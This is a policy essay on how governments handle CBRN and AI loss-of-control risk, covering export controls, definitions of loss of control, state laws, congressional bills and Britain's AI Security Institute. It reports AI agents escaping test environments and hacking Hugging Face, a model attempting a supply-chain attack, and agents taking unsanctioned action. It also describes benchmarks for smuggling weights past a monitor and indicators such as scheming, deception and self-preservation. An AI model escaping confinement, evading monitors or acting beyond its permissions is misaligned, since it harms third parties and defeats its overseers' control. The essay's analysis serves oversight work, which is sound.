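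The Biden administration gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Companies that followed it would check both the sequence and the customer, and report anything suspicious. NIST was to work with the industry on technical specifications, including ways to keep databases of dangerous sequences secure. Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening and report on it every year.

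The order required agencies that fund life-sciences research to make grants conditional on recipients buying synthetic DNA only from companies following the framework. It did not make screening compulsory for every company, so customers without federal money could still buy from companies that did not follow the framework.

When the science office published the framework in April 2024, it based its first list of dangerous sequences on existing control lists. A sequence raised concern if it most closely matched an agent covered by the select agent rules or the Commerce Control List. From October 2026, the framework was to cover other sequences known to make an organism or a toxin harmful. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and his AI Action Plan that July kept the idea of tying research money to screening.

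AI makes a list of sequences less reliable. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that protein-design software could rewrite proteins of concern so that their sequences no longer resembled those on the list. Screening programs missed many of the rewritten versions. After software patches, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have been harmful.

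Even so, screening suits this problem better than the order's other measures. Each DNA purchase has a sequence, a buyer and an address, and the supplier doesn't have to know whether an AI model helped the customer, or which one.

### Model weights go on the list and come off it

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added some AI model weights to the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued the rule, which also covered advanced chips. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) limited the control on weights to "certain closed" ones, meaning those the developer has not published. The new entry, 4E091, applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

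A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for some allies. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also made it a warning sign for cloud companies if a customer headquartered in certain countries wanted help training a model of this size.

The entry had the same four parts as the one for fermenters, but no test of what a model could do. It would have required a licence for any model with a long enough training run, even one that had learned no biology, and exempted a smaller model that was very good at biology. The entry was therefore not a weapons trigger, though it could have stopped the export of some models that might help with weapons.

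Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that officials would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration objected that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

The rule then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months because Commerce had announced its end in a press release, which does not repeal a regulation. In May 2026 GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

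BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the change, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists entry 4E091 among the deletions.

The November rule covers hardware again. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were commonly used to train models in 2023. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot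 avoid the rule just by spreading the chips over several buildings.

BIS justified the rule partly by the danger that advanced AI could help to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction". In the same sentence, it also cited conventional weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The rule restricts computing power for nearly every purpose, not only for work on CBRN weapons. Its main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

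### A letter to one company

By then, Commerce had already controlled two models without putting them on any list. On 12 June 2026 Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for something the public rules may not cover. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos or Fable. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

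Such letters come partly from counter-proliferation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce may privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that could involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used this power fairly regularly against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its letter to Anthropic relied on a similar power concerning foreign military intelligence and on its authority over emerging technologies. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

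The June halt was over hacking, but it resulted from a type of tool that officials had long used against weapons programmes. Having inherited such tools seems to make it easier for officials to act, even outside the CBRN category.

The letter stretched the law in at least two ways. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

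Commerce also acted without the usual interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee that an is-informed letter did not require their approval. He said that CAISI, another part of Commerce, assessed the models' risks.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to the restricted models, whether freely downloadable models had it too, and what criteria Anthropic would have to meet to end the restriction. A control list settles such questions in advance. For example, every fermenter of 20 litres or more needs a licence, whoever makes it, and a manufacturer can avoid the rule by selling a smaller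 one. Commerce had named two products without publishing a technical parameter. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

On 26 June a second letter exempted a group of named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's finding that Anthropic's cooperation had "yielded significant progress". Four days later the administration lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

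At the end of 2026, the Commerce Control List covers advanced chips but not model weights. Commerce has also shown that it is willing to stop a particular model by letter, though its legal basis for doing so is disputed. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could return to a public list once officials know which technical parameters worry them. It would publish those parameters in a temporary category, 0Y521, so that every developer would know the limit.

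### An item and a capability

Choosing those parameters would be difficult. Officials can identify and count items before anyone uses them, but somebody has to test a capability, meaning what a person can do with an item. A fermenter's volume is a fair guide to how much it can grow, but the features of an AI model that officials can identify and count are a much poorer guide to what a person can do with it.

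A biological design tool, a specialised program that proposes new proteins or genetic sequences, falls somewhere between a fermenter and a chatbot.

| | Fermenter | Biological design tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an official can count | Volume | Training operations, type of training data | Training operations |
| What determines the danger | Volume and fittings | Whether its designs work in a laboratory | What it can teach a particular user |
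| What changes it after release | Costly rebuilding | New data or further training | Further training, new prompts, added tools |
| How someone gets another | Buys or builds one | Copies a file | Copies a file or opens an account |

Control lists already include some biological software. In 2021 Commerce added software, written for DNA-making machines, that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. That entry was easy to write because it is tied to a listed machine, but a design tool that runs on an ordinary computer can't be tied to one. In January 2025 Commerce listed some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because they produce the kind of data used to train design tools.

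With enough effort, officials could write a control-list entry for the design tools themselves, because the tools do one kind of work and experts can say which tasks would be worrying. But vaccine researchers want the same abilities, so an entry strict enough to be effective would also cover a lot of legitimate research.

A general chatbot is much harder to list than a fermenter, which doesn't have to be measured again when its owner finds a better way to use it. A chatbot's score on a test of biological knowledge depends on how the examiner words the questions, whether the model can search the internet and how long it may work on an answer. If a model scores 40 per cent without tools and 65 per cent with them, and the legal limit is 50, whether it exceeds the limit depends on which score is used. An official could insist on the higher score, but a better tool released the following month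 may raise it again.

Model weights are also difficult to control because they are easy to copy. An illegal export of one fermenter transfers a single machine, but someone who copies a model's weights gets all of its capabilities and can make more copies at almost no cost. Once a developer publishes the weights, a licence comes too late. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

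The control lists and thresholds inherited from CBRN policy have worked best where officials can still check something definite, such as a chip shipment or a DNA order. NNSA's nuclear risk indicators were useful for a similar reason, since they described conversations rather than models.

### What a list for loss of control would contain

Somebody writing a control list for loss of control would probably start with the ingredients. For a biological weapon, these include a pathogen and the equipment to grow it, which officials can list separately. A model that escapes its developer needs servers, an internet connection and the ability to write code and use passwords. Every software company has these, so listing them would cover most of the computing industry.

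The list could name abilities instead, such as self-replication or hiding plans from a monitor. But measuring these raises all the problems of measuring a chatbot's knowledge of biology, and the risk also depends on whether the model would use the ability without instructions and what access its operators have given it. Two companies could run identical copies of a model, one in a sealed test environment and the other with control of its payment systems. Their risks would be very different, but an entry based on the model alone would apply equally to both.

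CBRN controls also have a second chance to work when a would-be attacker buys materials and equipment, because a supplier or licensing officer may notice the purchase. A loss of control may involve no purchase at all. This is perhaps the most important practical difference between the two risks, and it comes from the physical nature of weapons as much as from the history of government offices.

The best counter-argument is that compute thresholds apply whatever the risk. Under the 2023 order, a developer above 10^26 operations had to report regardless of whether its model's danger lay in pathogens or in escape. California's S.B. 53 covers both kinds of danger and uses the same number to decide which models it applies to. The November 2026 chip rule limits the training of advanced models for almost any purpose. Someone worried about loss of control could fairly say that the controlled ingredient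 for that risk is computing power, which is expensive and easier to count than most things on the Australia Group's lists.

This is right about which developers the government should question, but it does not settle what the answers should be. A count of operations identifies large models to examine, but the examiner still has to know what to look for. The count can also miss models, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers, and a finished model can often do better with more time on each problem. Neither change has to push the improved model's training past 10^26 operations.

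Still, S.B. 53 shows that the lack of a control list may matter little to a legislature. Because the bill's threshold did not depend on the type of risk, California's lawmakers could add loss of control to a developer's duties without deciding what equipment it required or which office would inspect it.

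## Loss of control, a risk without an office

Naming loss of control in a law, as California did in S.B. 53, does not settle which events count as one.

### Twelve scenarios from 130 works

Stix and colleagues found that definitions of loss of control differ on whether people might regain control and also on which AI systems the term covers. Some include failures that already occur in today's systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or even superintelligent AI.

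They then put the definitions aside and extracted 12 concrete scenarios from 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments. They compared the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and derived their three degrees of loss of control from this comparison. Their selection method may partly explain why they found so few, but the small number also suggests that much of the literature discusses loss of control without describing a concrete scenario.

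Stix and colleagues draw the boundary between the mildest degree, deviation, and the middle one, bounded loss of control, from American emergency planning. They use the economic threshold for a national-level event in the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and other agencies use to compare very different dangers. This puts the risk in terms emergency planners already know, but it also requires an estimate of the damage, which may not be available while the event is still going on.

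Whether an event counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes the live customer database. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would treat this as a loss-of-control scenario because its definition includes any system that acts contrary to instructions or beyond its intended scope.

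*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), counts control as lost only when the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the outcome. Under this definition, whether a lost database counts depends on whether the company kept a backup. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of oversight with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", which probably excludes a lost database.

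The choice of definition matters a great deal for staffing the office, which might receive reports every day under the Senate bill's definition but might wait years for the first one under RAND's.

### Misuse, malfunction and cyberattack

Loss of control also overlaps with three more familiar problems.

In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the system helps, whereas in a loss of control, the people responsible for a system want it to stop or do something else and can't make it. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* describes a test that falls somewhere between the two. A simulated user explicitly told Claude to break out of the closed environment its developer had confined it to, and Claude did, but it did not go on to hack anyone else. If the user had been a real criminal, most people would call the event misuse, even though the confinement would have failed in the same way.

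People can find and fix an ordinary malfunction, or at least switch off the faulty system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' evidence on loss of control includes models that complete code well but systematically fail to make it secure. A software company would normally call that a defect. It comes closer to a loss of control if thousands of organisations install the faulty code before anyone notices, and nobody can recall it all. Stix and colleagues deal with the overlap by treating malfunction as a possible cause of loss of control.

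The hardest cyberattack to classify happened in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, left its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. The agent had therefore been told to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

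The incident was both a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which counted tens of thousands of automated actions, and a loss of control at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice what its agent was doing until after the FBI had been told. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that lawyers have since brought in California. They allege that the breach violated the state's computer fraud law and that the agent's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

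The FBI investigates break-ins, so it could handle the part of this event that resembled an ordinary crime, but no federal agency had a comparable routine for finding out why the agent had left its test.

### What a home supplies

CBRN offices had a named adversary, a material to guard, a body of secrets, past incidents, an emergency plan and a responsible official. Most of these did not exist for loss of control.

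A terrorist group is a named adversary. Intelligence officers can watch it, and prosecutors can charge its members. In a loss of control, perhaps nobody wanted the harm, and the organisation at the centre is likely to be a respected company that supplies the government. A reorganisation would not change this, because it follows from the nature of the risk.

President Trump kept to the older habit of treating AI risk as misuse by people when he presented the White House accord with AI companies in September 2026. Duball reports that he expected people to use frontier models for good. If they did not, he said, "we are going to nab them", and he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies can pursue a person who misuses a model, but they have no procedure for a model that escapes human control.

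A counter-intelligence officer starts with a foreign service that is known to be hostile. An AI system under suspicion may instead be a product that millions of people use every day without trouble, and its developer may sincerely believe that it is safe. This difference remains even if a deceptive AI system is considered an adversary, and even though several of the warning signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose, such as deception, manipulation and the covert pursuit of goals, would also apply to a spy.

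Loss of control also lacks a material to guard, mostly because of the nature of the risk. A model needs no special ingredient to escape, except perhaps computing power. Guards and passwords can stop a thief from taking a model's weights, but they do not help if the model misbehaves while its owner is running it.

**A body of secrets.** Companies hold most of the expertise, as CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also found. The cause is mainly historical, and nothing about loss of control made this inevitable. If a national laboratory had trained the first large models, officials would have their own records of how those systems behaved and staff who could interpret them.

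CBRN planners can study real attacks, such as the Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), people often dismissed warnings about incidents like the one at Hugging Face as hypothetical or alarmist. Some AI security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979.

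For years there was no such accident, largely because AI systems were not capable of causing one. Officials could still have learned from smaller incidents, but nobody had built a system for reporting them. One possible model is the confidential system NASA has run since the 1970s, which lets American pilots report near misses.

AI companies have had much less reason to report theirs. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those inside their own systems, which can stay hidden (cited in CNAS, 2026). IAPS notes that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or incidents. The Hugging Face break-in did not immediately change this. The White House presented its testing framework to companies in early August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported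 that the final copy had no process for public incident reporting.

The incident did change what campaigners could ask for. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. A year earlier, they would have had to argue mainly from laboratory experiments.

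The federal government has written emergency plans for nuclear, radiological and biological incidents that specify which agency leads. Nobody had written one for loss of control, although nothing about the risk itself prevented it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, and no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be.

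Some related work had begun. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to work with industry on adding AI to existing incident response doctrine. The plan describes the problem as AI systems that fail and disrupt critical services, which is closer to an ordinary malfunction than to loss of control. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), was still "sketching the problem space", as its subtitle put it.

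Speed makes planning harder than for most CBRN threats. Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's models carried out their attack in hours, while a human hacker would have needed weeks. A plan that begins with a meeting of several departments would be too slow, so officials would have to decide beforehand who may order what.

CBRN threats had a responsible official until Congress dissolved Callahan's old office. The nearest equivalent for loss of control was the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden assigned in 2024 to test the autonomy of AI systems. The lack of a responsible official for loss of control is also institutional, since a president can assign the job with a single memorandum.

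In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a body that might have filled the gap. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him describing its task as coordinating the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. This mandate is mainly about staying ahead of other countries, and its reference to protection is broad enough to include almost anything.

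The Force has nevertheless begun to deal with safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, and other officials met the six companies that had signed the September accord. Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

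The accord commits the companies to monitor both the capabilities and the "alignment" of their models. Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so this commitment bears directly on loss of control. A federal official is now asking companies about the subject, with a fixed deadline. But the companies' promises remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the official has a much larger job elsewhere.

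### Two plans for a home

RAND and IST both tried to work out what an office for loss of control would do before there was one.

Somani and colleagues divide the work into detection, escalation and containment. For detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition and criteria, and governments would track large computing resources. For escalation, developers would write and practise procedures for raising an alarm, while governments would consider compulsory incident reports and protect employees who come forward. Developers would be mainly responsible for containment because they know their systems best, and governments would help them secure model weights.

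This comes close to describing the missing office's duties, but it does not settle who should take them on. The recommendations refer to "AISIs and relevant government departments". AISIs are AI safety institutes, the government testing bodies that several countries have created. When RAND published the report on 30 July 2025, the American institute had already become CAISI, and its listed examples did not include autonomy.

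Tkeshelashvili and colleagues start from "indications and warning," a method intelligence agencies use to watch for threats such as an invasion. Analysts first list the signs that would precede the event, then look for evidence of each one. The IST paper keeps the method's distinction between an indicator, a sign that would matter if it appeared, and an indication, documented evidence that it has appeared.

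The seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing an unintended goal in new situations after seeming to learn the right one in training
- drift, in which a model's behaviour gradually worsens after release

The observations are rated on a scale from 0, which is normal, through five warning levels. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real products, and Level 3 requires consistent patterns across several products or uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and correction no longer works.

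The method is attractive to a government because trained people already know how to use it. It also answers the complaint that loss of control is science fiction better than any other proposal, because an analyst could observe every indicator. The paper argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make the risk a national priority.

However, the Hugging Face incident fits the scale badly. It began in an internal evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed another company, which fits Level 4. The scale is based on the assumption that dangerous behaviour will move from the laboratory to products before it does damage. Here the behaviour reached the outside world during the developer's testing, and one of the two models involved had no users yet.

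A warning system also needs someone to receive the warning. Analysts who see signs of an invasion know which commanders to tell. IST ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, to test how well policymakers understood loss of control. It found a large gap in knowledge. The paper offers its framework to "organizations" without specifying which, and IST planned to continue the monitoring itself. A non-profit institute may do this well, but it cannot order anyone to act or force a company to share information.

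### What California and New York wrote down

State legislators moved faster than either proposal might suggest. CSIS sees signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act both begin with the amount of harm, then list ways a model might cause it. The table compares S.B. 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025.

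| | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| CBRN weapons | "Expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of such a weapon | The creation or use of such a weapon |
| Crimes by a model | A cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight | Conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a serious crime if a person did it |
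| Loss of control | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | No separate entry; a reportable incident may involve a model acting "other than at the request of a user" |

California's CBRN entry covers help that a model gives a person, which a developer can test for before release by asking the model for help. The loss-of-control entry covers something the model does by itself. It doesn't specify how far the model must evade control, or for how long, the points on which definitions in the literature disagree. The legislators avoided that dispute by requiring enormous harm under both entries.

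This makes the law easier to write but narrows what it covers. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control qualifies under its own heading only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another heading covers models that deceive their developers to subvert controls, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. On a plain reading, an agent that breaks into another company and injures nobody, as in the best-known loss of control so far, might fall outside both.

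Both states also gave an existing agency some role in handling the risk. Developers in California send their incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and put an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

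Two states therefore do assign loss of control to an office, the same one that covers CBRN weapons, whereas the federal government had assigned the two risks to different bodies. But an emergency agency or a financial regulator does not start with staff who can judge whether a model is evading control, and receiving a developer's report is easier than checking it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in carrying out S.B. 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Those choices surely include whom the state hires to read the reports.

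### Bills that choose a department

Members of Congress named loss of control in several bills before anyone agreed on which office should handle it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 listed it among the incidents that the Energy Department might have to evaluate. This would have built directly on existing CBRN work by giving the new risk to the department that already tested models for nuclear secrets. The department knows how to run classified tests and guard laboratories, but neither skill has much to do with why an AI system might ignore instructions.

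The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026, followed the state model more closely. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. ArcaMax quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praising the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. He opposed the part that would have overridden state laws.

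The draft federal framework included a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bar could have seriously weakened protection against loss of control, because the states had the only binding American rules on it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, the bar on state laws made it worse than nothing.

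On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks between the draft and the bill, which is fast for Congress. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary promised national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of "catastrophic risk". The term is broad enough for legislators worried about pathogens and those worried about rogue models to support the same bill. It also postpones deciding which experts the government would need.

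Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran answered that question the same day with a "kill switch" bill, introduced a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill would let DHS order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for a company without a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for one that disobeys a shutdown order.

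This proposal assigns responsibility more clearly than any earlier one. It names the event, the department that gives the order and the agency that defines the details. A cybersecurity agency suits the incident that prompted the bill, but it would be less suitable if the system had not broken into anything and was simply resisting correction inside a company that depended on it.

By December, the leading bills placed responsibility with the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues compare the three most serious proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules.

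| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Trahan; Obernolte not formally on the new version | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff's bill, announced on 3 December | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
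| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy, the only Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability and emergency orders to halt a model |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on loss of control. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they would test a system like OpenAI's unreleased one. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. In her office's announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

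The draft would also give CAISI two powers that have no real counterpart in CBRN policy. CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. An office with these powers could act on the conditions in which people might lose control, without waiting for a model to fail a test or escape.

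Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the new office would not have most of its powers until mid-2028. The bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Trump still opposed federal AI legislation when he announced the September accord.

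## What other governments did

In December 2026 Congress was still debating which American office should handle loss of control. Britain had given the job to a new institute three years earlier, and the European Union and China had since published official texts that list the risk alongside CBRN weapons. The table shows how far each had progressed through the five steps of uptake.

| | Responsible body | CBRN weapons | Loss of control |
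|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Testing | Testing |
| European Union | European Commission's AI Office | Binding, with a power to halt | Binding, with a power to halt |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Naming, with voluntary guidance | Naming, with voluntary guidance |

The two risks reached the same stage in all three places, so the gap between them in Washington did not appear everywhere. But officials often had more to draw on when dealing with weapons.

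### Britain gives both risks to one institute

Britain's institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 and later made permanent under the science department. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) lists four priorities for the institute's first tests. One is dual-use capabilities, which include "biological or chemical science" and "weapons acquisition". Another is loss of control, the risk that human overseers are "no longer capable of effectively constraining the system's behaviour". Testers would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene. The other two are harm to society and weak safeguards.

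UK ministers thought loss of control was less likely than misuse. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described humanity losing control of AI completely as the "most unlikely but extreme risk". In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute set its priorities for testing models before release. Its two subjects under misuse were chemical and biological capabilities, and hacking.

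The institute is "not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Companies give the institute access because they have promised to. It therefore gives Britain the first three steps of uptake for both risks, but not the fourth.

The institute's main partner on weapons is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. Dstl's site at Porton Down has housed government research on chemical weapons since 1916, and its scientists identified the nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute worked closely with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI (Kyle, 2025). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)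 reported that the institute's roughly 100 employees included weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

No department had an equivalent group for loss of control, so the AI Security Institute borrowed methods from engineers. *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published in May 2025, describes two from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control and looks for commands that could be given wrongly, too late or not at all.

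The British agenda sets out in detail the plans for testing loss of control but withholds everything about dual-use science, so outside researchers can criticise those plans much more easily than the plans for testing weapons.

### What the British tests measure

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for both risks. In one study, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 in 100 succeeded with a model. The participants only wrote protocols, although the institute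 has confirmed in a laboratory that some of the models' protocols work.

For loss of control, the institute tests abilities a model would need to escape. Its self-replication benchmark has 50 tasks, each covering part of what a model would have to do to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model tries to smuggle out a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job and being monitored by another AI system. The best models' success rate on the self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

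The virus study measured uplift. The replication tests, like the American hacking tests, do not show whether a model would act without instructions. In a job advertisement for a new team, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that risk models for loss of control were "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. It wanted the team to draw on the national security community, as the weapons work already did. This is probably the best British evidence that inherited expertise mattered, because one institute took on both risks at the same time and got further on weapons, where it had established specialists to draw on.

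In 2026 the British AI Security Institute lost control of AI agents during a routine hacking test. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists an incident report on the test, in which the agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Unlike the American agencies that faced the Hugging Face break-in, the institute had staff whose work included loss of control, though in this case they were investigating their own employer.

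### A new name in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the institute's focus as risks with security implications, such as the use of AI "to develop chemical and biological weapons", cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but it does not mention loss of control. It names Dstl, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners.

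Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated the list in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, and added a warning about "the risks of tomorrow". He said some of these might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. Kyle named a partner agency each for weapons, hacking and crime, but cited a scientific report for the risks from the models themselves.

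The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence (AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*). Kyle's letter describes a narrower partnership, in which defence scientists help assess a model's knowledge. But the new name suggests that ministers found security easier to justify in public than safety.

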